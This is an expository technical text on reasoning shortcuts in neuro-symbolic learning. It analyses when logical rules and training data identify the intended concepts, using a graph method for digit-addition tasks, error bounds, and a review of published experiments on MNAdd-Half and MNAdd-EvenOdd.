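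Remappings can also be counted by how they behave on the training scenes alone. On the footage just described, the 48 fitting remappings behave in only three different ways, depending on where they send (1,1). Each way comes in 16 versions, which differ only on unseen scenes. As coverage improves, the count over training scenes rises from three to 27, while the count over all scenes falls from 48 to 27. New kinds of scene leave less freedom outside the data, but they also add scenes to the data on which the concepts can be wrong. A count of shortcuts therefore means little unless one knows which scenes it covers.

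### Rules that give everything away

Under $Y = 2C_1 + C_2$, each label corresponds to exactly one combination of concepts, so each combination in the data is identified independently of the others. With full coverage, only the identity remapping fits. If one combination is missing, four remappings fit, because nothing constrains where that combination is mapped.

For a free extractor, therefore, the identifiability theorem applies only when there is full coverage and a separate label for every combination of concepts. A driving rule would need separate labels for going, waiting for a pedestrian, waiting for a light, and waiting for both. Such labels already amount to concept annotations, so the theorem isn't needed in the case where it applies.

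Ordinary rules are far from meeting this condition. When the label is the sum of two handwritten digits, there are 100 possible pairs and 19 labels, and only the sums 0 and 18 come from a single pair. Even with all 100 pairs in the data, a free extractor has to get only (0,0) and (9,9) right, and the formula gives about $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ remappings that fit the data.

Marconato and colleagues tested this case in 2023 with a network that read both digit images together, and counted only runs that came close to the best likelihood. With all 100 pairs in the training set, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models had learned a shortcut, as had 82.9% of those trained with the semantic loss and 100% of the logic tensor networks. These rates are high, but if training had picked one of the $10^{78}$ optima at random, no model would have found the intended one. The network was probably constrained in practice,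 because its convolutional layers process both halves of the image with the same filters, which may favour reading each digit separately. The number of groundings the labels permit is therefore a poor guide to how probable each one is.

### XOR and the effect of a shared classifier

XOR shows most clearly how much depends on the extractor. Its label classes are {(0,0), (1,1)} and {(0,1), (1,0)}. Each combination can map to either member of its class, so under full coverage a free extractor can fit the labels with 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 remappings, 15 of which are shortcuts. One of these shortcuts, an example in the overview by Marconato and colleagues, sends both members of the first class to (0,0) and both members of the second to (0,1). The first output is then always 0 and the second is already the XOR, so the rule only copies what the extractor has computed.

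Suppose instead that the same small classifier reads each bit separately. It can only report the bit correctly, flip it, always output 0, or always output 1. The last two produce equal bits for every input and therefore the label 0, which is wrong for (0,1). The first two give the right label for every input, because flipping both bits never changes whether they differ.

The restriction has reduced 16 fitting remappings to two, with no change to the data. (Giving each position its own classifier would allow 16 candidates in place of four, but the same two would remain.)

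Sharing the classifier also changes what the data need to contain. The combinations (0,0) and (1,1) rule out none of the four candidates, because a shared classifier gives equal bits the same output, and the XOR of two equal outputs is 0, as required. The combination (0,1) alone eliminates both constant classifiers and leaves the correct one and the flip. Covering all four combinations eliminates no more candidates than that.

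With three bits, as in the parity task described earlier, even the flip goes, because flipping three bits always changes the parity. Write $\hat\alpha$ for the shared classifier and $\oplus$ for XOR. The 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues observes that two combinations are enough:

$$\hat\alpha(0) \oplus \hat\alpha(0) \oplus \hat\alpha(0) = 0, \qquad \hat\alpha(0) \oplus \hat\alpha(0) \oplus \hat\alpha(1) = 1$$

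Two equal bits cancel under XOR, so the condition from (0,0,0) reduces to $\hat\alpha(0) = 0$, and the condition from (0,0,1) reduces to $\hat\alpha(1) = 1$. These two combinations are enough to identify the grounding, whereas even all eight are too few for a free extractor. Consistent with this, when the researchers repeated their parity test with networks that handle each bit separately, none of the networks learned a shortcut.

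Sharing the classifier across positions matters here, as does separating the bits. If each of the three positions had its own classifier, flipping any two bits would preserve the parity. Four groundings would then fit even under full coverage, the intended one and three that flip a pair of bits. Whether a given support is large enough therefore depends on the rule and the extractor as well as the data set.

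### Results about error rates

A separate line of theory from statistical learning concerns whether low error on the labels guarantees low error on the concepts. The overview by Marconato and colleagues reports two such results, which require different things of the data.

Yang and colleagues, in 2024, defined the *knowledge complexity* of a rule as the average number of combinations that the label excludes:

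$$\text{KC}(K; p^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*(Y)} \Big[ \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{1}\{ c \text{ is inconsistent with } y \text{ under } K \} \Big]$$

A high complexity means that labels are informative. The maximum is $|\mathcal{C}| - 1$, reached when each label that occurs rules out all combinations but one. By their theorem, if the complexity is below this maximum, some free extractor has zero label error and a concept error that grows without limit.

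Concept error can grow without limit even when the extractor is wrong on very few images. The theorem measures concept error by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true combination, which is infinite if an extractor gives the true combination probability 0 on any share of the images, however small. An extractor that makes this mistake in one frame out of a million therefore has infinite concept error. The theorem proves that a wrong grounding exists, but does not establish how much of the data it gets wrong.

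This definition uses the distribution of the labels, $p^*(Y)$, so the true combinations affect the complexity only through the labels they produce. Under the stop rule, a go label excludes three combinations and a stop label excludes one, so if a share $s$ of the frames has the label stop, the complexity is $3 - 2s$. Footage that is half empty roads and half scenes with both a red light and a pedestrian scores 2. Footage with all four combinations in equal numbers scores 1.5, because three quarters of its frames are stops. The second data set is better, because it leaves 27 fitting remappings while the first leaves 48, but it gets the lower score.

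Knowledge complexity is therefore useless as a measure of coverage. It reaches its maximum exactly when each label in the data can be produced by only one combination, which is the condition derived above for a free extractor to ground every seen combination correctly. Reaching the maximum does not show whether unseen combinations are grounded correctly. Under $Y = 2C_1 + C_2$, the complexity has its maximum value of 3 even if the data contain only empty roads.

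He and Li's 2025 analysis is closer to the counting theorem. They turn a learning task into a *derived constraint satisfaction problem*, a search for values that meet conditions obtained from the task. According to the overview, they prove that the task is learnable if and only if this problem has exactly one solution. If it has several, even unlimited data will not identify the true concepts, and the remaining concept error depends on how much the solutions disagree.

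They count only shortcuts that cause concept errors on the training distribution, so their count corresponds to the one over training scenes. For footage of empty roads and scenes with both a red light and a pedestrian, this count gives three solutions, while the count over all scenes gives 48. All three give the same concepts for the empty road, so no concept error can remain on those frames. They differ on the scenes with both, where a trained network may predict the red light, the pedestrian or both.

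Disagreement measures how much the solutions differ, which a count of them does not. Thousands of solutions that differ only in how they treat one rare scene are a much smaller problem than two solutions that differ on every frame, as the correct classifier and its flip do for XOR.

Results of this kind bound the error on the training distribution, so they exclude every shortcut only under full coverage, as Marconato and colleagues point out in the overview. If some combinations are missing from the training data, a network can satisfy the bound and still ground them wrongly. The same limit applies to the learnability result that Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 for shared classifiers, although a shared classifier that has learned each individual digit correctly is unlikely to get a new pair wrong.

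## When a few combinations are enough: digit addition

An unconstrained extractor can misread almost every pair of handwritten digits and still get all 100 sums right. The usual remedy is to cut the image in half and pass both halves through the same classifier. The classifier then reads each digit the same way wherever it appears, so anything one pair establishes about the digit 5 also holds in every other pair with a 5. Nine well-chosen pairs are then enough to determine all ten digits, although fifty badly chosen pairs can leave every digit undetermined.

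### Two sums and four digits

Suppose the training set contains only images of 4 + 5, with the label 9, and of 3 + 2, with the label 5. Write $\hat\alpha(i)$ for the digit that the shared classifier outputs when it sees the digit $i$. The labels impose two conditions:

$$\hat\alpha(4) + \hat\alpha(5) = 9, \qquad \hat\alpha(3) + \hat\alpha(2) = 5$$

The first has ten solutions, from 0 and 9 to 9 and 0, and the second has six. They share no digit, so any solution of one goes with any solution of the other, and 60 groundings of the four digits fit. (The other six digits never appear, so the classifier can read them as anything. The counts here leave them out.)

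| Training pairs | Groundings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 | 60 |
| the same, with 5 + 5 | 6 |
| the same, with 5 + 3 | 6 |
| the same, with both 5 + 5 and 5 + 3 | 1 |

Because one classifier reads both halves of the image, the pair 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to output 5 for a 5. The pair 4 + 5 = 9 then forces it to output 4 for a 4, even though no new image contains a 4. These pairs would not constrain a free extractor in this way. The digits 2 and 3 are still undetermined, with the same six solutions as before.

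The pair 5 + 3 = 8 links the readings of all four digits but doesn't determine any of them. If the classifier reads 5 as $5 + t$, it has to read 3 as $3 - t$ to get this sum right. The other two sums then require it to read 4 as $4 - t$ and 2 as $2 + t$. All four outputs lie between 0 and 9 only if $t$ is between −2 and 3, which gives six groundings. At $t = 1$, for example, the classifier reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 3, 2, 3 and 6, and all three sums are still correct.

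So either extra pair alone leaves six groundings. After 5 + 5, all six assign the correct values to 4 and 5, whereas after 5 + 3, five of the six assign a wrong value to every digit. With both pairs in the data, $t$ must be 0 and only the intended grounding fits.

### Digits as nodes, pairs as edges

The same reasoning works for any list of pairs. The rule and the counts that follow come from working through the equations by hand, except where a source is named.

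Let $d(i) = \hat\alpha(i) - i$ be the classifier's error on the digit $i$. If the pair $(i, j)$ is in the data, the two outputs have to add up to $i + j$, so the errors have to cancel:

$$d(i) = -d(j)$$

We can draw each digit as a node and each observed pair as an edge between its digits. The order of the digits makes no difference, so 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 are the same edge. Two digits joined by an edge have errors of the same size and opposite sign. One digit's error therefore determines the error of every digit in its *connected component*, meaning every digit that a chain of edges connects to it.

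If the component contains a cycle with an odd number of edges, following it from one digit back to itself reverses the error's sign an odd number of times. That digit's error therefore equals minus itself, so it is 0, and so is every other error in the component. The pairs 2 + 3, 3 + 4 and 2 + 4 form such a cycle and fix all three digits. A pair of equal digits is a cycle of length one. Marconato and colleagues used only this case in 2023, noting that the condition $\hat\alpha(c) + \hat\alpha(c) = 2c$ identifies the digit $c$.

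A component without an odd cycle splits into two sides, $A$ and $B$, with every edge running from one side to the other. Adding the same number $t$ to every output on side $A$ and subtracting it from every output on side $B$ then leaves all the sums unchanged. The only limit on $t$ is that outputs have to stay between 0 and 9. If the component has at least one edge, the number of groundings that fit it is

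$$1 + \min(\min B,\; 9 - \max A) + \min(\min A,\; 9 - \max B)$$

The 1 stands for the intended grounding. The second term is the largest possible upward shift of side $A$, and the third is its largest possible downward shift. For the pairs 4 + 5, 3 + 2 and 5 + 3, side $A$ is {2, 5} and the other side is {3, 4}, so the formula gives 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. If the data contain several components, the total is the product of their counts.

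A classifier that fits the data gets each component entirely right or entirely wrong, since any shift other than 0 changes every digit in it. Adding an edge between two digits on opposite sides of the same component makes no difference, however many images come with it. Even fifty pairs, half of all those possible, can therefore fail to determine the grounding. For example, if the digits 0 to 4 are on one side and 5 to 9 on the other, and the training set contains every pair that takes one digit from each side, in both orders, then six groundings fit, and five of them misread all ten digits.

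The range limit sometimes fixes a component that has no odd cycle. If 0 and 9 are on the same side, shifting in either direction would push one of them out of range, so $t$ must be 0. The pairs 0 + 5 and 5 + 9 put them on the same side with only two edges. Pairing 5 with each of the other nine digits fixes all ten, and no list of eight pairs can. A component without cycles has one edge fewer than it has digits, and only one component can contain both 0 and 9. Every other component needs an odd cycle, and so at least as many edges as digits.

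The number of different sums in the data is a poor guide here. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, write that if the training set covers all sums from 0 to 18, processing the digits separately avoids the remaining shortcuts. That is true if the training set contains every pair of digits, but covering every sum is not enough. Suppose 4 and 6 appear only with each other. Pairs of the other eight digits can still produce every sum from 0 to 18, but 4 and 6 form a separate component. Nine groundings of that component fit the data, and eight of them are wrong.

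As with parity, it matters that the positions share one classifier. With separate classifiers for the left and right digits, the graph has twenty nodes and every edge joins a left node to a right node, so there are no odd cycles. The pair 5 + 5 then has nine solutions instead of one. Only the range limit can then fix a reading, and fixing all twenty takes at least 18 pairs, though full coverage is still enough.

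Sharing a classifier is natural for digits because both positions show the same kind of object. "Red light" and "pedestrian" are different kinds of object, so no single classifier can serve for both. In their 2024 experiments, described below, Marconato and colleagues shared networks where they could, but noted that this was not possible with their driving data set.

### Two published lists of pairs

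Researchers have built two variants of the addition task in which shortcuts survive even a shared classifier. Bortolotti and colleagues include both in their benchmark suite so that others can compare repairs on them. MNAdd-Half uses the digits 0 to 4 and comes from Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*. Its training pairs are:

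- 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 1 = 1
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

The pair 0 + 0 fixes 0, and 0 + 1 then fixes 1. The digits 2, 3 and 4 form a second component, with 2 on one side and 3 and 4 on the other. The classifier in this task can output only 0 to 4, so 4 replaces 9 in the formula, and three groundings fit. The first is the intended one, the second maps 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 2 and 3, and the third maps them to 4, 1 and 2. Marconato and colleagues also count three. The count depends on which outputs are allowed, and would be six if they ran from 0 to 9.

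The paper's main text describes 0 as the only digit that the data determine, while its appendix lists both 0 and 1. The graph supports the appendix. Adding one more pair, 3 + 4, would complete an odd cycle through 2, 3 and 4 and leave only the intended grounding.

MNAdd-EvenOdd is the task from the 2023 experiments mentioned earlier, with 16 of the 100 pairs. Ignoring order, these are eight sums:

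- even digits: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12, 2 + 8 = 10
- odd digits: 1 + 5 = 6, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12, 3 + 7 = 10

The even digits form a chain, 0–6–4–8–2, and the odd digits form another, 5–1–9–3–7, neither of which has a cycle. In the even chain, 0, 2 and 4 can all shift up by the same whole number from 0 to 5 if 6 and 8 shift down by that number, which gives six groundings. The odd chain also has six, so 6 × 6 = 36 groundings fit the data.

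Marconato and colleagues counted 7 × 7 = 49 solutions in 2023, and the 2024 paper repeats the figure. They went through the possible outputs for the digit 8 and excluded 0, 1 and 3. But 3 is possible, because the classifier can read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and all four even sums still hold. They should instead have excluded 2, which would require an output of 10 for the digit 4, and 9, which would require −1 for the digit 0. This leaves the outputs 3 to 8, so the correct number is six, not seven. The solution they dropped is half of the exchange of even and odd digits that the task was meant to allow. The mistake doesn't affect any of their experiments.

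For a third list (0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3), their count matches the formula. Two groundings fit these sums, the intended one and one that maps 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 0, 1 and 4. In the 2023 experiments, networks trained on these sums with the semantic loss had F1 scores of 99.5 out of 100 on labels and 0.0 on concepts.

MNAdd-EvenOdd also shows how much the choice of one further pair matters. The table adds a single pair to the list.

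| Added pair | Position in the graph | Groundings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| none | two separate chains | 36 |
| 0 + 8 = 8 | opposite sides of the even chain | 36 |
| 0 + 4 = 4 | same side of the even chain | 6 |
| 0 + 5 = 5 | joins the chains, with 0 and 9 on opposite sides | 6 |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | joins the chains, with 0 and 9 on the same side | 1 |

In every grounding that fits the data, the errors on 0 and 1 are each zero or positive. The sum 0 + 1 = 1 requires the two errors to add up to zero, so both must be zero, and the two chains then force the error on every other digit to be zero too. The pair 0 + 8 is just as new to the network but rules out no groundings.

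### What trained networks learned

In 2024, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on both tasks with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and logic tensor networks. They tested each network on new images of the training pairs and on images of all remaining pairs. The table shows the accuracies, averaged over five runs. "Digits" is the share of individual digits the network read correctly.

| Task and method | Sums, training pairs | Digits, training pairs | Sums, other pairs | Digits, other pairs |
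|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Half, DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| MNAdd-Half, semantic loss | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| MNAdd-Half, logic tensor networks | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd, semantic loss | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd, logic tensor networks | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

On MNAdd-Half, the graph predicts these figures almost exactly. A network with either shortcut reads 0 and 1 correctly and misreads 2, 3 and 4. Counting both orders, the training list has seven pairs, and six of their 14 digits are a 0 or a 1. If all seven pairs are equally common, the network reads 6/14, or 0.43, of the digits correctly. In the other 18 pairs, 14 of the 36 digits are a 0 or a 1, which gives 0.39. Of these 18 pairs, only 1 + 1 gets the correct sum, so the accuracy on their sums should be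 1/18, or 0.06.

DeepProbLog matches all three predictions to two decimals, and logic tensor networks come within 0.01. The semantic loss differs from the predictions only on the sums of the other pairs. In these experiments it computes the sum with an extra trained layer instead of the rule. Its training data contained only the sums 0, 1, 5 and 6, so that layer had no example showing that 1 + 1 = 2.

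A network can thus be trained on every digit, classify each digit the same way in both positions, get 98% of sums right on familiar pairs, and still fail on nearly every new pair. A shared classifier labels a digit the same way in new pairs as in familiar ones, whether or not the label is correct.

The accuracies varied by only about 0.01 between runs, so none of the 15 networks can have learned the intended grounding, although it is one of just three that fit. If training chose among the three at random, all 15 networks would miss it in only about one in 440 experiments, so something in the training must favour the shortcuts. Training may favour groundings with fewer distinct outputs. A network using the shortcut that reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 has to separate only the 3 from the other two digits, which may be easier than separating all three. The accuracies can't confirm this, because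 they are the same for both shortcuts.

The 2023 experiments on MNAdd-EvenOdd provide some support for it. Marconato and colleagues published tables of which digits their best networks confused, and the networks for DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks used only three of the ten outputs. Of the 36 groundings that fit, only two use so few. One reads every digit as 2, 4 or 6, and the other reads every digit as 3, 5 or 7. The evidence is thin because it rests on one selected run for each method and DeepProbLog did not fit the sums well.

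The 2024 results on MNAdd-EvenOdd are harder to interpret. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss had near-zero digit accuracy on training pairs, as expected, because a shift in both chains misreads all ten digits. But DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks got only about 70% of the training sums right, so they had not learned any grounding that fits the training data.

It is also doubtful whether these networks used one shared classifier for both digits. The authors write that the same network extracts both digits, but their description of the architecture lists an encoder that takes both digits at once. A shared classifier reads a digit the same way in any pair, so its digit accuracy can differ between the two tests only because some digits are more common in one than in the other. For logic tensor networks, an accuracy of 0.28 on the training pairs would then imply at least 0.21 on the others,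 but the reported figure is 0.09. These results therefore don't look like those of a shared classifier, though the results on MNAdd-Half do.

The 2024 paper's method, BEARS, is meant to make networks' confidence reflect their uncertainty. It trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for disagreeing about the concepts. On MNAdd-Half with DeepProbLog, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy in digit readings from 0.69 to 0.37. Digit accuracy stayed at 0.43 because disagreement among networks can show that a digit's identity is undetermined, but not what the digit is.

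### A bound based on repeated digits

The graph gives an exact answer for a classifier that gets every training sum right. Real classifiers make mistakes, so it is also useful to bound the error on digits when the error on sums is small. Wang and colleagues (2023) proved such a bound for shared classifiers when the rule is *k-unambiguous*, where $k$ is the number of positions the classifier fills. This means that filling all $k$ positions with any class $i$ gives a different label from filling them all with any other class $j$.

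Addition has the property for any number of digits, since $k$ times $i$ differs from $k$ times $j$ when $i \neq j$. The XOR of two bits lacks it because (0,0) and (1,1) have the same label. This matches the earlier finding that a shared classifier can flip both bits undetected.

For such a rule, the theorem bounds the concept risk $R_C$, the probability of misreading a single item, by a constant times a root of the label risk $R_Y$, the probability of a wrong label:

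$$R_C \le \text{const} \cdot R_Y^{1/k}$$

The root comes from the chance that a single class fills all the positions. Let $e_{ij}$ be the probability that a randomly drawn item belongs to class $i$ and that the classifier reads it as $j$. Adding up $e_{ij}$ over all pairs of different classes gives $R_C$. If the $k$ items are independent draws, the probability that all of them belong to class $i$ and that the classifier reads all of them as $j$ is $e_{ij}^k$. The label is then certainly wrong, because the rule is $k$-unambiguous. These events exclude one another for different choices of $i$ and $j$, so

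$$R_Y \ge \sum_{i \neq j} e_{ij}^k$$

Ten digits allow 90 possible confusions. For a given $R_C$, the sum on the right is smallest when all 90 are equally likely, where it equals $90\,(R_C/90)^k$. For two digits ($k=2$), rearranging gives $R_C \le \sqrt{90\,R_Y}$.

This guarantee is weak unless the label error is tiny. If one sum in 10,000 is wrong, the bound limits the digit error to 9.5%. If one in 100 is wrong, the limit is 95%, which is too loose to be useful. With three digits per sum, the limit is 93% even if only one sum in 10,000 is wrong.

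For addition, the bound is also far too pessimistic in many cases, because the argument uses only images in which every digit is the same. Suppose 1% of digits are sevens and the classifier misreads every seven but no other digit. Only one image in 10,000 contains two sevens, and the argument counts only the errors on those images. But the classifier gets the sum wrong whenever an image contains a seven, which is about 2% of the time.

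The theorem assumes that each position is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the probability of any combination is the product of the frequencies of its digits. That product is above zero for every combination of digits that occur at all, so all these combinations are in the support. The theorem therefore assumes full coverage over those digits, and it doesn't apply to a data set from which someone has removed pairs.

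MNAdd-EvenOdd violates the independence assumption. If its digits were drawn independently at their training-set frequencies, about 11% of images would contain two equal digits. The bound depends on such pairs, but the training set contains none. Addition is still 2-unambiguous here, yet a classifier can misread all ten digits and get every training sum right.

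## Rare combinations and finite samples

The identifiability theorems depend only on whether a combination is in the support, not on how common it is. Real training uses a finite sample and stops short of the objective's best possible value, so frequency matters too.

### Combinations that a sample misses

The support discussed so far is the *population support*. The *sample support* is the set of combinations that a particular data set contains, and only this set constrains training. If a combination has probability $p$, then $n$ independent examples all miss it with probability

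$$(1-p)^n$$

If a pedestrian without a red light occurs in one frame in 10,000 ($p = 0.0001$), about 20% of data sets with $n = 16{,}000$ frames lack the scene, and a pedestrian output that never fires fits those data sets perfectly. A 95% chance of at least one example requires about $3/p$ frames, or 30,000 here.

Video frames aren't independent, which makes the combination more likely to be missed. Suppose the 16,000 frames come from 160 clips, and each clip shows the combination either throughout or not at all. The sample then has only 160 chances to include it, and the probability of missing it rises to 98%.

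He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, turn this calculation into a sample size for tasks with a unique grounding. They assume an extractor that treats all images of one class alike and never merges two classes. Let $\kappa$ be the probability of the rarest combination in the support and $|\mathcal{B}|$ the number of combinations in it. A sample of $N$ examples misses any given combination with probability at most $(1-\kappa)^N \le e^{-\kappa N}$, so it misses at least one of them with probability at most $|\mathcal{B}|e^{-\kappa N}$. This is below $\epsilon$ if

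$$N > \frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \frac{|\mathcal{B}|}{\epsilon}$$

The proof bounds the probability of an incomplete sample by $\epsilon$, although the theorem presents $\epsilon$ as a limit on the concept error. An extractor that fits a complete sample has no concept error, so $\epsilon$ limits the average error over many data sets. The error of an extractor that fits a single incomplete sample may be much larger than $\epsilon$.

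With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and four combinations, the rarest of which has probability 0.0001, the formula gives about 44,000 examples. For twenty yes/no concepts, it gives about 18 million, even if all combinations are equally common.

Many tasks need far less, because a wrong remapping goes undetected only if the sample misses all of its distinguishing combinations. This happens with probability $(1 - P(D(\alpha)))^n$, where $P(D(\alpha))$ is the total probability of those combinations. In digit addition with equally common pairs, a shared classifier that swaps 3 and 5 gets 34 of the 100 sums wrong, so only about one in 4,000 samples of 20 pairs would fail to reveal the swap. The silent pedestrian output has only one distinguishing combination, so if that combination is rare, no other combination in the data can reveal the error.

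### Twenty frames in ten thousand

A data set can contain the distinguishing combination and still give training little reason to learn the right grounding. Take 10,000 frames, of which 1,000 show pedestrians and 3,000 show red lights:

| | Red light | No red light |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 980 | 20 |
| No pedestrian | 2,020 | 6,980 |

If the red-light output works and the pedestrian output never fires, the car gets only the 20 lone pedestrians wrong. Its label accuracy is 99.8%, even though it has found none of the 1,000 pedestrians. The pedestrian output itself is still correct on 90% of frames, because those frames have no pedestrian.

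In general, let $E_C$ be the probability that a remapping gets at least one concept wrong and $E_Y$ the probability that it gets the label wrong. A wrong label requires a wrong concept, so

$$E_Y = P(D(\alpha)) = E_C \times P\big(D(\alpha) \mid \alpha(G) \neq G\big)$$

The last factor is the share of concept mistakes that cause label mistakes. Here it is 20 out of 1,000, so a concept error of 10% produces a label error of 0.2%. If pedestrians and red lights were independent and 30% of frames still showed a red light, the factor would be 0.7 and the label error 7%. The earlier bound with exponent $1/k$ can limit concept error for shared classifiers because it assumes independent draws.

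Training maximises log-probability, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. But the extractor can keep its loss low without detecting pedestrians, by giving its pedestrian output the same value $q$ in every frame. If it detects red lights perfectly, the best value of $q$ is 20/7,000, or about 0.003, and the average loss is 0.014 per frame. A model that detected everything but gave each correct label a probability of 98.6% would have the same loss.

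The 980 frames that show pedestrians at red lights don't help either, because once the red-light output reaches 1 on them, the pedestrian output no longer affects the probability of stop. The network will probably learn red lights first, since 2,020 frames show them alone. If it does, only 20 positive examples are left to train the pedestrian output.

Twenty images are so few that a large network could memorise them by their backgrounds, reach 100% label accuracy in training and still miss the next lone pedestrian. The identifiability theorems do not cover this case because they assume unlimited data. Mislabelled images can also outnumber the real examples. If annotators wrongly marked 0.5% of the empty roads as stops, they would add 35 false examples to the 20 real ones.

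A held-out test set may not reveal the fault. A random test set of 1,000 frames contains two lone pedestrians on average, but there is a 13.5% chance that it contains none, in which case the faulty extractor gets a perfect score.

### Mistakes that the rule makes cheap

In the driving example, one mistake carried little penalty because the data were uneven. The rule can have the same effect even when every value is equally common. *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Tsamoura, Wang and Roth, 2025) studies this effect as *learning imbalances*, which are large differences between classes in how often a trained classifier misreads them. An earlier version, *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2024), gives an example in which the same classifier reads two handwritten digits and the label is the larger digit.

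Suppose the label is the larger of two digits, and the classifier reads every 0 as 1. It then gets the label wrong only for the pair (0,0). If all pairs are equally common, (0,0) makes up 1% of the data, so a classifier that misreads a tenth of all digits still gets 99% of labels right. A classifier that reads every 9 as 8 gets the label wrong for all 19 pairs that contain a 9. With unlimited data the labels rule out both mistakes, but it usually takes many more examples to expose the first.

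To turn this into a bound, Wang and colleagues fix the label error and search for the classifier with the highest error on one class. When digits are equally common, the bound rises fastest with the label error for 0 and slowest for 9. When labels are equally common, 0 becomes the easiest digit. This is because zeros have to make up 32% of the digits for the pair (0,0) to make up a tenth of the data, while nines make up only 5%. The table gives the label error when the classifier misreads a tenth of the examples of one digit.

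| Mistake | Digits equally common | Labels equally common |
|---|---|---|
| one 0 in ten read as 1 | 0.19% | 1.90% |
| one 9 in ten read as 8 | 1.81% | 0.98% |

When the researchers trained a network on equally common digits, 0 was indeed the hardest to learn.

They also trained on the maximum of three, four and five digits, with 3,000 examples each. With the semantic loss and balanced digits, the classifier's accuracy was 84%, 74% and 60%. The all-zero combination, the only one that rules out reading 0 as 1, is missing from a sample of that size with probability 5%, 74% and 97% respectively. This misreading can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, because a classifier that misreads only zeros still gets 90% of digits right. Labels are also less informative when there are more digits (with five, 41% of all combinations have the label 9), and the researchers used only some of the combinations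 behind each label to save computation.

Accuracy on the three-digit task fell from 84% with balanced digits to 71% when the most common digit was 15 times as frequent as the rarest, and to 67% at 50 times. These are averages over three runs, and the balanced runs had a standard deviation of 12 points. In a different task, where the label is the nearest shared category of two photographs, accuracy rose from 70% with balanced classes to 75% when the most common class was 50 times as frequent as the rarest. Whether imbalance helps or hurts seems to depend on the rule.

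### Which solution training finds

When several groundings fit the data, theory alone does not predict which one a network will learn. Takemura and colleagues write that it may learn any of them, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* adds that ordinary gradient training has no way to escape a shortcut once it reaches one. Experiments show that networks are not equally likely to learn each grounding, and that frequencies influence which one they learn.

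Some of the best evidence comes from an appendix to *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, in which Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained a shared digit classifier on sums modulo $k$, for $k$ from 2 to 10, with 100 to 25,600 examples and ten runs per setting. A classifier fits these labels if it reads each digit as some digit with the same remainder modulo $k$. Whether it chooses at random within each group of digits that share a remainder or reads the whole group as one of its members, it should get one digit per group right on average, or $k$ of the ten digits. The table compares this prediction, which is not in the paper, with the digit accuracy of DeepProbLog.

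| $k$ | Predicted | 100 examples | 25,600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 9.8% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 30% | 11.0% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 40% | 10.7% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 9.9% | 11.9% |
| 6 | 60% | 15.1% | 55.8% |
| 7 | 70% | 11.8% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 13.3% | 78.8% |
| 9 | 90% | 13.6% | 89.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 10.2% | 3.1% |

With 25,600 examples, the prediction is within about four points except when $k$ is 2, 5 or 10, where the network learned almost nothing. These values all divide ten, so if digits are equally common, remainders are too. A single digit then carries no information about the label, and gradient descent probably has no signal to start learning from. For other values of $k$, some remainders are more common than others, so the label probabilities depend on the digit.

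Uneven remainders may also explain which groundings the network avoided. When $k$ is even, a classifier can shift every remainder by $k/2$ and still fit the data, but get every digit wrong. For $k$ of 4, 6 and 8, such groundings make up between a fifth and a third of all that fit, but the average accuracies are too high for the network to have learned them often. Early in training, the network's guesses are spread over all ten digits, so their remainders occur in roughly the true proportions, which favours the unshifted grounding.

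Takemura and Inoue's main experiment on biased data starts from MNAdd-Half, whose four sums are consistent with three groundings. It then adds pairs in steps, keeping the training set at 10,000 examples and training for five passes each time. Adding 0 + 2 connects the digits 2, 3 and 4 to 0, which is already fixed, so only the intended grounding remains.

Two methods started at 41% digit accuracy, which is what a network scores if it reads only 0 and 1 correctly. Adding 0 + 2 to the training data raised NeurASP, which uses a logic solver, to 97% and the paper's own matrix-based method to 68%. The matrix method reached 99.5% only when 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 were added too. By the counting argument, those two pairs are redundant, since only one grounding fit the data without them. They may have helped because they give the network more examples in which misreading a 3 or a 4 makes the sum wrong.

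Other methods failed throughout. Logic tensor networks stayed at 19.1%, the score for reading every image as a 0 (or every image as a 4), and DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2%. A shortcut that fits the data cannot produce either score, because every grounding that fits reads 0 and 1 correctly. DeepProbLog got 98% of labels right in the 2024 experiments on the same four sums, so its 0.2% here looks like a problem with the training setup. Takemura and Inoue attribute the differences between methods to how directly each one ties network outputs to logical statements, but the failed runs only weakly support that explanation.

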